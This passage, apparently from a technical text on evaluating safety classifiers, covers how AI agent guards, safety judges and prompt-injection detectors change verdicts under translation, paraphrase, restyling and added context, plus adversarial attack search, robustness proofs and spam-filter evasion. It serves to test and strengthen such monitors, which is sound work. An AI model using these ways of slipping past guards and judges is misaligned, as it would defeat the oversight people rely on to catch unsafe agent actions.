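A classifier's errors may depend on the language a user writes in or the format in which it receives a web page, so results are worth separating by language and format as well as by attack family.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 guards, which are classifiers that check each action an AI agent proposes before the agent takes it. The test set had 868 safe and 352 unsafe actions. They translated the user's original request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, but ran some guards on only the first three. They changed nothing else, so any change in a guard's verdict had to come from the language of the request or from random variation in the guard.

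Nemotron Nano 9B had the largest loss of detection. It caught 7.4 percentage points fewer unsafe actions, or about 26 of the 352, when the request was in Amharic. Every statistically significant loss of detection was in a guard with fewer than ten billion parameters. Larger open models tended instead to wrongly flag more safe actions. Nemotron 3.5 30B flagged 5.0 points more of them with Amharic requests and 4.7 points more with German ones. Large commercial models barely changed. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave identical verdicts in every language, but it also gave the same verdicts with no request at all, so the request had no influence on them.

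The language in which a safety system performs worst is hard to predict. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found that every family of safety classifier it tested scored highest in English. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably AI models themselves, rather than classifiers, refuse harmful requests in ten languages. Of their 61 combinations of model and settings, 22 failed most often in English. Sixteen of those were versions of Grok, so the result may reflect one developer's training more than languages in general. But a tester who checked only rare languages, expecting them to be the weakest, would have missed these failures in English.

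For false alarms, the equivalent measure is the highest rate in any group of benign inputs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, built a test from pairs of web pages that differ only in whether they contain a prompt injection. Their own detector had a false-alarm rate of 1.35% when it read the pages as HTML and 7.40% when it read the same pages as Markdown, a simpler text format. Detection also fell, from about 98% to 94%. The operator usually picks the format, so this gap is not one that an attacker can exploit at will. It does mean that the HTML result is of little use to an operator whose agent reads Markdown. (Most of the researchers work at Perplexity, which makes a browser agent, but this comparison does not flatter their detector.)

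### Why the minimum looks worse than it is

The main objection to the worst-family detection rate is that, on average, it underestimates the true lowest rate. Test sets often contain only a few dozen examples of each family, so each family's measured rate depends partly on chance, and the lowest one is likely to have come out low partly by chance.

Suppose a test has twelve families of 20 attacks each and the classifier truly detects 70% of every family. For a single family, the chance of at least m detections in 20 is

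P(at least m) = the sum, for i from m to 20, of C(20, i) × 0.7^i × 0.3^(20 − i)

where C(20, i) is the number of ways to choose i attacks out of 20. The worst of twelve independent families has at least m detections only if all twelve do, which has probability P(at least m)¹². Adding up these probabilities for m = 1 to 20 gives the expected number of detections in the worst family, 10.6 out of 20. The expected worst-family detection rate is therefore about 53%, although no family has a true rate below 70%.

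The size of the bias depends on how many families there are and how large each one is:

| Families | Attacks in each | Expected minimum when every true rate is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 61% |
| 12 | 20 | 53% |
| 50 | 20 | 46% |
| 12 | 100 | 62% |
| 12 | 500 | 67% |

A tester who tries 50 attack families will report a lower minimum detection rate than one who tries three, even for the same classifier. Comparing published worst-family rates from different tests would therefore penalise thorough testers, and a vendor could improve its figure by testing fewer families.

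Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same effect in fairness research, where the groups are usually demographic. They simulated 5,000 people split into 5 to 150 groups and computed six common measures of inequality between groups, including the difference between the best and worst groups. All six overestimated the true differences, and did so more as the groups became smaller and more numerous.

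This objection is strong when the differences are small. If the figures for A and B came from a single day's test instead of being known exactly, the 95% confidence interval would be about 27% to 73% for A's 10 out of 20 on family Y, and about 46% to 68% for B's 46 out of 80 on family X. We could not tell from such data which detector does better on its worst family. Telling 50% from 57.5% reliably would take roughly 700 attacks from each family.

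Chance cannot plausibly explain MTK's failures. Each of the four worst families in the earlier table had 500 prompts, far too many for a classifier with a true detection rate of 70% to catch only one by bad luck. A small sample can also reveal a failure that severe. If a classifier catches none of 20 attacks from a family, the 95% upper bound on its detection rate for that family is about 14%. Adjusting for the tester having looked at twelve families raises the bound only to about 24%.

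The language results fall in between. The 7.4-point loss for Amharic is the largest drop among 77 combinations of guard and language, so it is probably somewhat overstated. But Nemotron Nano 9B lost at least three points in all five languages, which would rarely happen by chance. The 1,220 actions in the test came from only 58 different user requests, and a few of those requests caused most of the changed verdicts, so the actions provide less evidence than 1,220 independent ones would. For example, when one request was in Turkish, TS-Guard blocked 92% of the associated actions, up from 12%.

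### Reducing the noise

One remedy is to ignore families below a minimum size. Tehabsim and colleagues counted a family as a failure only if it had at least 50 prompts. At a true rate of 70%, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points for a family of 50 prompts and about four points for a family of 500.

The drawback is that small families disappear from the results. Lum and colleagues object to this in fairness research because it hides the groups that are already most neglected. In security, it is also a problem because a family may be rare in the test set only because attackers have not needed it yet.

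Merging small families keeps them in the test but averages their detection rates, which can hide a low one. Three of the twelve jailbreak families use the same persuasion technique with prompts written by different language models, and they have only 19, 44 and 37 prompts. On Llama-3, MTK caught 60 of these 100 prompts, but only 15 of the 37 written by Llama-2 (41%), and an attacker could choose to use only prompts written by Llama-2. When feasible, collecting more attacks from the small families is better than dropping or merging them.

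A confidence interval for each family shows readers how much to trust the minimum. With twelve families, a tester who wants to be 95% sure that all the intervals contain the true rates needs to widen each one to about 99.6% confidence. Another option is to split the test set in half, find the worst family on the first half and measure its detection rate on the second. This avoids the bias because chance results in the first half don't affect the second measurement. But if the chosen family isn't truly the worst, the result will be too high.

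The bootstrap, a popular way to calculate intervals, can fail here. It draws new samples at random from the test results, recalculates the measure for each, and reports the range. Lum and colleagues tried it on the variance between 100 groups with equal true performance. The 95% intervals did not contain the true value in any of 1,000 simulations, because resampling added a second layer of noise to the noise already in the test results. When the researchers subtracted both layers, the intervals contained the true value 99% of the time, and 93% to 95% of the time when the groups' true performance differed. Resampling the minimum has a similar problem, since some family's measured detection rate may fall by chance in each new sample.

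Pooling uses the results for all families to improve the estimate for each one. The first step is to find out how much the families truly differ. Lum and colleagues use a correction that dates from the 1950s:

true variance between families ≈ observed variance − average sampling variance

In the example of twelve identical families, the two terms on the right are about equal, so the estimated true variance is close to zero and chance explains the whole spread. For MTK on Llama-3, the observed variance between the twelve detection rates is 0.079 and the average sampling variance is 0.002, so chance accounts for only about 3% of the spread.

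The second step pulls each family's rate towards the mean of all the families, and pulls small families harder:

pooled rate = g × measured rate + (1 − g) × mean rate

g = V / (V + s²)

V is the true variance from the first step, and s² is the family's own sampling variance. For MTK on Llama-3, pooling would raise the estimate for the family of 37 prompts from 41% to 43% and leave SAA at 0.2%.

Zhang and colleagues use a more elaborate form of pooling. Their statistical model uses four inputs to predict whether an AI model will refuse a prompt: the AI model's general safety, the difficulty of the prompt, the difficulty of the language, and an adjustment for that prompt in that language. They assume that most of these adjustments are close to zero unless there is strong evidence otherwise, which lets the statistical model make predictions for combinations of prompt and language with little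 or no data. Even for a language left out of the fitting entirely, its predictions of safe and unsafe responses had an AUROC of 0.875.

Pooling treats an unusual result from a small family as probably luck, but a small family with an unusually low detection rate is what an attacker hopes to find. Suppose that true detection rates across families center on 70%, with a standard deviation of five points, and that the classifier detects only 6 of the 20 attacks in one family, or 30%. The pooled rate for that family would be about 62%. If the true rate is 30%, pooling has hidden the weakness. Pooled rates are a sensible way to compare classifiers, but a low raw rate in a small family is still a reason to collect more attacks of that kind.

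### Families that nobody has tested

None of these remedies helps with attacks that are absent from the test. Adding an attack family to the test can lower the minimum detection rate but never raise it. Apart from noise, the worst-family detection rate is therefore an upper limit on how well the classifier does against an attacker who can invent new families.

ISO/IEC treats this problem as unavoidable in biometrics. Variations in age, thickness, moisture and mixture could yield tens of thousands of species of fake fingerprint from existing materials. Testing them properly would take hundreds of thousands of attempts, and ISO/IEC warns that the resulting error rates would still not apply to new materials. Language allows at least as many variations, and creating a new jailbreak requires no physical materials.

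A developer can get some idea of the problem by leaving one known attack family out of the training data and testing on it. For example, the training data for the linear probe in Tehabsim and colleagues' study contained none of the test attacks. The probe separated malicious from benign prompts well on data like its training data, but at a 5% false-alarm rate it detected at most 0.2% of SAA prompts on three of the four language models and 46.6% on the fourth, Mistral. These tests show how well a classifier detects families that are new to it but already known to researchers, and an attacker who designs a new family to evade that classifier has no reason to make it resemble the known ones.

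## Stability of the verdict when the input is altered

Attackers may get past a classifier by rewording a known attack instead of developing a new type. Ordinary users also write the same request in different words, formats and languages. A detection rate measured on one version of each attack does not show how the classifier would treat other versions.

### Stability, robustness and resilience

*Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2021) sets out formal definitions. Let g(x) be the classifier's verdict on an input x, and let A(x) be the set of altered versions an attacker could send instead. The tester must choose what A(x) contains, for example every email that differs from the original by at most one link.

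- The classifier is stable on x if g(z) = g(x) for every z in A(x).
- It is robust on x if it is stable on x and g(x) is the correct label.

If a filter flags any email with more than ten links, and attackers can add or remove one link, the filter is unstable on emails with ten or eleven links because one link changes the verdict. It is stable but not robust on a phishing email with three links, because it lets every version pass.

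Stability alone does not show that a classifier is good. Calzavara and colleagues point out that a classifier that always gives the same verdict is stable on every input. For example, a detector that never raises an alarm is perfectly stable but finds no attacks.

Training a classifier for stability can push its scores towards "safe". Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, trained six safety classifiers to give similar scores to different phrasings of the same reply from an AI model. One method used the average score of a set of phrasings as the target for all of them. It greatly reduced the number of changed verdicts, but apparently by pushing scores towards "safe", and some of the retrained classifiers no longer gave any phrasing a confidently unsafe score. Accuracy on a separate benchmark fell by about 1%. A method with more cautious targets left more changed verdicts than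 averaging did in most cases, but raised accuracy by 2% to 3%.

Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs on which a classifier is robust, can never exceed accuracy, because a classifier must label an input correctly to be robust on it. This limit makes a constant classifier easy to spot on a balanced test set, where it scores 50%, but not when attacks are rare. On the hypothetical network, the silent detector has a robust accuracy of 99.990%, while detector A's can be at most 99.899%. Testers should therefore measure robustness separately on attacks and on benign inputs. On attacks alone, the silent detector scores zero and A can score up to 90%.

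Robust accuracy also depends on exactly which inputs are in the test set. Suppose the link filter is tested on ten phishing emails with twelve links each. Removing one link leaves eleven, which the filter still flags, so it is robust on all ten emails. If each email had eleven links instead, removing one would be enough to evade the filter, and it would be robust on none of them. Calzavara and colleagues give the example of a small decision tree whose robustness is 0.7 on one test set and 0.4 on another, although the two sets are very similar and represent the same population.

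They propose a third property, resilience, to fix this. Let N(x) be the neighbourhood of x, the inputs that could just as easily have been in the test set in its place. A classifier is resilient on x if it is robust on x and stable on every input in N(x). It doesn't have to be correct on the neighbours, because nobody has labelled them. If emails with one link more or fewer count as neighbours, the filter is not resilient on a twelve-link email, because it is unstable on the eleven-link neighbour. Both versions of the ten-email test then give a resilience of zero. In the decision-tree example, both test sets give a resilience of 0.4.

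Resilience cannot exceed robustness, so it is the more cautious measure, but it requires proving that the verdict is stable for every input in the neighbourhood. Calzavara and colleagues do this for decision trees by computing, from the trees alone, a region in which no permitted change alters the verdict. Nobody can map every possible rewording of a sentence in this way, so testers of text classifiers try a limited number of them.

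### Flip rate, mean detection and worst-of-k detection

One measure of stability is the flip rate, the share of altered inputs whose verdict differs from the verdict on the original. It is easy to compute because it requires no labels, but it doesn't distinguish a new mistake from a corrected one.

The other two measures apply to attacks. Suppose a tester writes each attack in k wordings:

mean detection = detections across all wordings / (number of attacks × k)

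worst-of-k detection = attacks detected in every one of the k wordings / number of attacks

Worst-of-k detection is a practical estimate of robustness on attacks. The difference between the two measures is easiest to see with 100 attacks, five wordings of each, and a classifier that detects 90% of the attacks in every wording:

| Pattern of misses | Mean detection | Worst-of-five detection | Attacks with mixed verdicts |
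|---|---|---|---|
| The same ten attacks in every wording | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Independent in each wording | 90% | 59% | 41% |
| Ten different attacks in each wording | 90% | 50% | 50% |

The middle row follows from 0.9⁵ = 0.59. The mean is 90% in all three cases, so it cannot show whether rewording helps an attacker.

Counting an attack as detected only if the detector catches all five wordings can reverse the ranking of detectors A and B. Suppose A's misses are independent across wordings, while B misses the same 40 attacks however they are worded. A's worst-of-five detection rate is then 59%, and B's is 60%. If every attacker tries all five wordings and false alarms stay the same, A's errors cost about $51,000 a day at the earlier prices, compared with $40,500 for B.

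Worst-of-k detection assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker, which is realistic for a chatbot filter that refuses a prompt and lets the user try again. On a network where one alarm is enough to expose an intruder, repeated attempts help the defender. If A's misses were independent, it would miss all five wordings of an attack only once in 100,000 attacks.

The result also depends on k, the number of wordings tested for each input. If misses were independent, A's worst-of-20 detection would be only 12%, so the figure is hard to interpret without k. The tested wordings are a small sample of the possible ones, so true robustness can be lower than measured, especially against an attacker who searches for wordings the classifier misses.

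Published flip rates need careful reading because researchers count flips in two ways. Some count each altered input separately, while Pinneri and Louizos count an original as flipped if any of its paraphrases changes the verdict. If each paraphrase independently has a 5% chance of changing the verdict, the first method gives a flip rate of 5%, but the second gives 23% with five paraphrases and 54% with fifteen.

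The flip rate also depends on the mix of inputs. Pinneri and Louizos found that, before the retraining, fewer than 1% of replies with a confidently safe score had a paraphrase that changed the verdict, compared with 36% to 75% of replies with a confidently unsafe score, depending on the classifier. A test set of mostly safe replies would therefore give a low flip rate even if paraphrasing could change many of the unsafe verdicts.

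### Experiments with restyled and translated inputs

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested whether the style of an AI model's response affects safety judges, which are classifiers that decide whether a response is harmful. They took 100 responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as bullet points, as a news report and as a story. People then labelled the rewritten responses without seeing the original labels. Each cell gives the share of harmful responses that the judge missed, followed by its false-alarm rate:

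| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% / 22% | 14% / 16% | 24% / 20% | 36% / 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% / 10% | 48% / 10% | 52% / 8% | 70% / 4% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% / 12% | 2% / 12% | 4% / 16% | 2% / 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% / 12% | 2% / 10% | 2% / 10% | 12% / 6% |

For three of the judges, the story style increased misses and reduced false alarms, much as a higher threshold would. These changes partly offset each other, so WildGuard's accuracy fell only from 93% to 91% even though its misses rose from one in 50 to six in 50. With so few responses, WildGuard's change and most of the smaller ones could be due to chance, but HarmBench's rise from six misses to 18 is much harder to attribute to chance.

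The totals also don't determine worst-of-k detection. HarmBench's mean detection over the four versions is 78.5%, but the share of harmful responses it catches in all four could be anywhere from 14%, if its misses overlap as little as possible, to 64%, if they overlap as much as possible. Narrowing this range would require the verdicts on individual responses.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger compared individual verdicts in their test of guards for AI agents. They translated users' requests and also reworded each one in English in six ways: with typing errors, in four styles written by a language model, and in a paraphrase written by a person. They included a placebo that changed only the spacing, because a guard's verdicts can vary for reasons unrelated to wording.

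The placebo was essential for interpreting the flip rates. One guard, gpt-oss-120b, changed 14.9% of its verdicts under the human paraphrase, but it also changed 12.7% under the placebo. Averaged over the six English rewordings, the flip rate exceeded the placebo's by at most 1.4 percentage points for every guard except AgentDoG (1.8 points) and ShieldAgent (3.5 points).

Rewording requests in English significantly reduced detection in only one case, when terse wording lowered gpt-oss-120b's detection rate by 1.3 points. The effects on false alarms were larger but inconsistent. A polite, wordy style cut Nemotron 3 Nano 4B's false-alarm rate by 4.8 points but raised Qwen 3.5 9B's by 3.0 points.

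Translating requests into Swahili changed 12.1% of ShieldAgent's verdicts, compared with 1.6% under the placebo. Yet its false-alarm rate fell by 5.3 percentage points and its detection rate by only 0.6, so the changes corrected more errors than they introduced.

Flips can also cancel out. Nemotron 3 Nano 4B changed 10.8% of its verdicts in Swahili, or about 132 of 1,220. Its false-alarm rate rose by 2.5 points and its detection rate by 1.7, a net increase of only about 28 alarms, so roughly 80 verdicts changed to an alarm and 52 changed the other way. The average error rates therefore miss most of the flips, even though a flip could let an attack through or flag a legitimate user's input.

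Part of the translation effect may come from a language mismatch within the guard's input. In about 60% of the tested actions, the agent's log restated the original English request, so the guard received a translated request alongside an English restatement. TS-Guard's flip rate exceeded the placebo's by 4.1 points on these actions and by 2.4 on the rest, which suggests that it reacted partly to the mismatch. This explanation is tentative because other guards showed the opposite pattern and it was proposed after the results were known.

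Changing the material around a query can have a similar effect to rewording it. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, added five Wikipedia passages to each query, as a system that looks up documents before answering would. They tested five classifiers on 6,795 harmful and 1,569 harmless queries and distinguished negative flips (right to wrong) from positive flips (wrong to right).

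The average flip rates were similar, at 10.9% for harmful queries and about 14% for harmless ones. On harmful queries, 72% of flips were negative, changing a correct verdict to a wrong one, so the classifier missed queries it had previously caught. On harmless queries, only 33% were negative, and the other flips removed false alarms. The added passages seem to have pushed the classifiers towards "safe" in both cases, which the flip rate alone would not have shown.

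### Checking that the altered input keeps its label

All these measures assume that an altered attack is still an attack. When it isn't, they lower the score of a classifier that correctly labels it harmless. Suppose that 5% of rewordings make an attack harmless, and a perfect classifier lets these pass. The test counts them as misses, so the classifier's mean detection rate appears to be 95%. With five rewordings per attack, each becoming harmless independently, its worst-of-five detection rate would be 0.95⁵, or 77%, whereas a classifier that flags every input would score 100% on both measures.

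The safest approach is to have people relabel the altered inputs. In the study by Eiras and colleagues, the new labels matched the originals in 100% of cases for bullet points and stories and 99% for news reports, so changes in meaning cannot explain HarmBench's extra misses. This check becomes expensive with thousands of inputs.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger altered only the 58 user requests and left the actions and their labels alone, so they had less to check. A person read all 580 English rewordings, placebos, and German, French and Turkish translations, rejected none and repaired one. Nobody on the team could read Swahili or Amharic, so they checked those translations with two AI judges and by translating them back into English. These translations had the weakest checks, and they produced the largest single loss of detection and the highest flip rates.

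Pinneri and Louizos automated the whole process with a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, which generated the paraphrases and then discarded those it classified as having changed the meaning. They tested this filter on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Only 64% of the pairs that the model classified as equivalent had a human rating of at least four out of five.

That figure probably understates the filter's precision on the paraphrases, because precision depends on the base rate. Only about 25% of the test pairs were equivalent by this standard, and the filter accepted 57% of those and 10% of the others. If 80% of the generated paraphrases kept their meaning, the same acceptance rates would give a precision of about 96%. But nobody measured the real share, and even if only 4% of the accepted paraphrases were bad, they would noticeably inflate a flip rate that counts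 any change within a set.

Some of the published examples are debatable. Pinneri and Louizos treat "Prevent any unauthorized access" as a paraphrase of "Don't let anyone in", and LLaMA Guard's safety score rises from 0.21 for the original to 0.90 for the paraphrase. But the paraphrase allows authorised people in, so some of that rise may be justified.

For software, the equivalent question is whether an altered malicious program still works. The survey *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual assumption that an "oracle" can tell whether two files have the same function. In practice, the oracle is a human analyst or a sandbox, an isolated environment where the file runs under observation.

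### Changes that should alter the verdict

A classifier that ignores the altered part of its input will never change its verdict. In Demirkiran and Ernstberger's experiment, Gemini 3.8 Flash's verdicts did not depend on the request, but it was still one of the most accurate guards, with a detection rate of 97.7% and a false-alarm rate of 1.2%, because the log contained everything it needed. Ignoring the request would be a serious fault on tasks where the request determines whether an action is acceptable.

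Testers can detect this fault by including changes that should alter the verdict. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of tests for AI judges, pairs paraphrases with rewritten responses that keep the topic and structure but reverse the correct label. A good judge should give the same verdict on the paraphrases and a different one on the responses whose label was reversed.

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested how AI judges' verdicts respond to rewrites of the written safety policy they follow. Three annotators certified that some rewrites had exactly the same meaning as the original. Other rewrites deliberately made a strict policy lenient. Four AI judges assessed records of what AI agents had done, with repeated runs to measure random variation.

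Rewrites with the same meaning changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond that variation. Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe, so the policy did affect the judges' verdicts. The smallest effect of the policy switch is more than three times the largest effect of an equivalent rewrite, so Weng and colleagues' conclusion that the judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength is too strong for these figures.

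They also checked whether flips fell on cases that were hard to judge. One of their datasets has a strict and a lenient human label for each record, and they treated a record as ambiguous if the two labels differed. Some instability is reasonable on ambiguous records, since people disagree about them too. But between 18% and 43% of all flips were on clear cases that had been reworded without changing their meaning. For a larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, the share was 31%, even though equivalent rewrites changed no more of its verdicts than random variation did. Because this is a share of flips rather than of all verdicts, a judge that rarely changes its verdict can still score badly.

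## Robustness scores: performance under deliberate attack

Worst-of-k detection relies on a list of rewordings written before the test. An attacker can instead keep revising an attack based on the classifier's responses until it gets through. Robustness scores estimate how well a classifier withstands this kind of search.

### Estimating robust accuracy

To estimate robust accuracy, a tester first decides which changes the attacker may make. For each test input, the tester then searches for a permitted change that causes a wrong verdict. The estimate is the share of inputs for which the search finds none.

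The permitted changes usually have a size limit, called the perturbation budget and written ε. For numerical features, a budget of 0.1 often means the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.1 in either direction.

Random changes make a poor search. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the example of a system that fails on one variation in a billion. A million random tries would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Better searches use the gradient, which shows how the classifier's loss (a measure of its error) would change if each feature moved slightly. The simplest one moves every feature by the full budget in whichever direction increases the loss:

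x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss at x)

The fast gradient sign method is a one-step attack. An iterative attack, such as projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. If a step changes a feature by more than the budget allows, the attack moves the feature back to the limit.

A search for successful attacks gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. If the search evades the classifier on 15 of 100 inputs, robust accuracy on those 100 inputs is at most 85%, and it could be much lower because a better search might succeed on more of them. Pintor (2025) notes in *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarking of Machine Learning Models for Real-World Deployments* that a failed attack does not show that no successful one exists.

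A proof gives a lower bound. Software calculates a range that is guaranteed to contain the classifier's score for every permitted version of an attack. If the whole range is above the threshold, no permitted change can evade the classifier. But the calculated range is often too wide. Suppose a score is 3 + u − u, where the attacker can set u anywhere from 0 to 1. The score is always 3, but software that bounds each term separately concludes only that it is between 2 and 4. With a threshold of 2.5, the proof would fail even though evasion is impossible. So:

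share proved robust ≤ robust accuracy ≤ share that survives the search

*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports both bounds for several neural networks. A PDF file is a tree of objects, and the researchers let the attacker insert or delete anything within a certain number of the tree's main branches. They compared ordinary training with two ways of making a network more robust. One adds altered malware to the training data. The other uses proof software during training to reduce the worst possible error over all permitted changes. Each cell gives the share of malicious test files that the researchers proved robust, followed by the share that survived a gradient-based search:

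| Permitted change | Ordinary training | Trained on altered files | Trained with proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete within one branch | 90.3% to 98.5% | 98.5% to 99.8% | 99.7% to 99.8% |
| Delete within two branches | 49.8% to 88.4% | 87.5% to 91.4% | 85.3% to 91.0% |
| Insert within one branch | 0% to 0% | 0% to 84.6% | 91.9% to 99.97% |

The network trained on altered files has a robustness score against insertion somewhere between zero and 84.6%. The search sets the upper bound, but the proof guarantees nothing, so the search result alone is not enough to conclude that protection is fairly good. The network trained with proofs is certainly better here, because its lower bound is above the other network's upper bound. For deletion within two branches, the two networks' ranges overlap, so the results cannot show which is more robust.

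The bounds also show that training a classifier to withstand one set of changes can weaken it against another. When the researchers trained another network to withstand insertion in any branch, at most 67.1% of malicious files were robust to deletion within one branch, compared with at least 90.3% under ordinary training.

*Case Study* (2024), which tests neural networks that detect malware, combines search and proof. It first tries 500 randomly altered versions of an input and attempts a proof only if the network labels all of them correctly. Inputs with neither an evasion nor a proof remain undecided, and their share is the gap between the two bounds. Since random search is weak, many undecided inputs may have evasions that a stronger attack would easily find.

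Proofs cannot replace searches for every classifier because, as Pintor notes, they are feasible only in simple cases. Carlini and colleagues add that a proof usually covers only the inputs in the test set. Such a proof guarantees nothing about new malicious files or about changes outside the permitted set.

### Signs of a weak attack

Most published robustness figures come from searches alone, so their value depends on how good the search was. A classifier can look robust because the attack was badly designed or stopped too early. Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks that can expose this:

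- An iterative attack should do more damage than a one-step attack.
- A larger budget should never help the defender, because it permits every change that a smaller budget does.
- Doubling the number of steps should make little difference. If it makes the attack more successful, the original search was too short.
- With an unlimited budget, the attack should succeed on every input, since the attacker could simply turn it into a copy of a benign one.
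- An attack that uses the classifier's gradients should do better than one that sees only its outputs.

The last check detects a common problem called gradient masking. If a classifier's score stays flat under small changes to the input and then jumps, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow and fails. An attacker who ignores the gradient and tries larger changes may still succeed.

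The PDF experiment fails the check on larger budgets. For the network trained on altered files, the share of files that survived the search rose from 84.6% when the attacker could insert content into one branch to 87.3% with 41 branches and 94.7% with all 42. True robust accuracy cannot rise this way, because the other two tests also allowed every one-branch insertion. The researchers concluded from the rise that their search was ineffective against that network. Reusing the successful one-branch changes would have kept the other two figures at or below 84.6%.

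A related mistake is to report each attack's results separately. If two attacks each evade a detector on 30 of 100 malicious files, the detector withstands both attacks on anywhere from 40 to 70 files, depending on how much the successes overlap. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend counting an input as robust only if every attack tried fails on it.

Passing all these checks does not prove a classifier is robust. Carlini and colleagues warn that completely ineffective defences could probably pass them. They also consider standard attacks insufficient, because developers tuned them against older defences. A proper test needs an adaptive attack, designed by someone who knows how the new defence works and is trying to defeat it.

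The record of published defences supports this advice. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues wrote that other researchers had quickly shown most proposed defences to be ineffective, though most of that work was on image classifiers. Pintor gives four examples in which measured robust accuracy fell from between 35% and 94% to between 0% and 9% after researchers corrected faults in the attack. Similarly, some safeguards for AI models did well on fixed sets of attacks but much worse against testers who adapted to the safeguards.

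### Security evaluation curves

A robust accuracy figure applies to one budget, but testers rarely know how much effort an attacker will make. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, proposed measuring performance over a range of attack strengths. Their method starts with a description of the attacker:

- **Goal:** what the attacker wants, such as getting as much spam as possible past a filter.
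- **Knowledge:** what the attacker knows about the training data, the features, the learning method and the classifier's parameters, and whether the attacker can see its verdicts.
- **Capability:** which inputs and features the attacker can change, by how much, and whether the attacker can also tamper with the training data.

The tester works out the best attack available to such an attacker, applies it to the test data at increasing strength, and plots the classifier's performance at each step.

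One of their three applications is a choice between eight spam filters. Each filter adds up the weights of the words in an email and flags the email if the total is above a threshold. The filters used two learning methods, a support vector machine and logistic regression, with vocabularies of 1,000 to 20,000 words. The attacker wanted to get as much spam as possible through, knew every word's weight, and could change spam but not legitimate email. The attack strength was the maximum number of words the attacker could change in each email.

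The best attack on such a filter is easy to find. Suppose the threshold is 2 and a spam email contains "winner" (weight 2.0), "pills" (1.5) and "free" (1.0), for a score of 4.5. The attacker can disguise a suspicious word by misspelling it, or insert a word typical of legitimate email, such as "meeting" (−1.2). It is best to make these changes in order of weight, largest first, ignoring the sign. Disguising "winner" lowers the score to 2.5, still above the threshold. Disguising "pills" as well lowers it to 1.0, and the email gets through. The filter therefore detects this email at an attack strength of one word and misses it at two.

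Because the score is a simple sum, no other choice of words could lower it further. The search is therefore exact for this set of changes, so the upper and lower bounds, which usually differ, are equal.

Biggio and colleagues trained the filters on 10,000 emails and tested them on the next 10,000 in chronological order. They measured partial AUROC up to a false-alarm rate of 10%, because losing a legitimate email is much worse than receiving spam. Without an attack, all eight filters performed about equally well, so nobody could have chosen between them from an ordinary test. Logistic regression with 20,000 words was clearly the best at every attack strength. Even so, changing 30 to 50 words got all the spam past any of the filters.

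Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming by default that the attacker knows every weight. This is pessimistic, but details of a defence tend to leak, and a classifier that withstands a fully informed attacker will also withstand a less informed one with the same capabilities.

For a neural network, a tester can build the whole curve by searching for the smallest change that makes each input evade the classifier. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) takes this approach and treats the resulting curve as the main tool for evaluating robustness. Robust accuracy at a budget of ε is the share of inputs whose smallest successful change is larger than ε. If five attacks need changes of at least 0.02, 0.05, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.30, the classifier detects two of them at a budget of 0.10. The curve is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, because the search may miss the smallest change and find a larger one.

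*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) shows why a curve is safer than a single point. The ranking of classifiers can depend on which budget the tester picks and how the tester measures the size of a change. The main drawback of a full curve is the computing time that strong attacks need on large datasets.

### The Robustness Index

Many users would prefer one number to a curve. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, propose the Robustness Index, which is the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to a chosen maximum:

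Robustness Index = (1 / ε_max) × ∫ accuracy(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε_max

An index of 1 would mean perfect accuracy at every budget. If the attack always finds the smallest successful change, the index equals the average size of that change as a share of ε_max. This average counts the change as zero for inputs that the classifier already gets wrong and as ε_max for inputs that need a larger change.

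Rajhans and Khawarey calculated the index for small neural networks on two datasets. One has 11,000 web addresses, labelled as phishing or legitimate, and the other has 175,000 records of normal and malicious network traffic. They scaled each feature by its standard deviation, so the maximum budget of 0.3 let the attacker move every feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations. They tested each network with a one-step and an iterative attack, then retrained it with some one-step attacks in the training data:

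| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Index, one-step attack | Index, iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, ordinary training | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Phishing, retrained on attacks | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Intrusion, ordinary training | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Intrusion, retrained on attacks | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

(Another table in the paper gives slightly different values for ordinary training, including 0.615 and 0.756 for phishing.)

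They conclude that retraining makes both classifiers considerably more robust with little loss of accuracy. But the iterative attack did less damage than the one-step attack in every row, which is one of the warning signs Carlini and colleagues describe. At the maximum budget, the one-step attack cut the phishing classifier's accuracy to 0.30, while the iterative attack left it near 0.72.

Rajhans and Khawarey acknowledge that this is counterintuitive. They explain that the one-step attack uses the full budget at once, whereas the iterative attack takes small steps and repeatedly returns to the permitted range, so its overall change can be smaller. They add that earlier studies of tabular data found similar behaviour.

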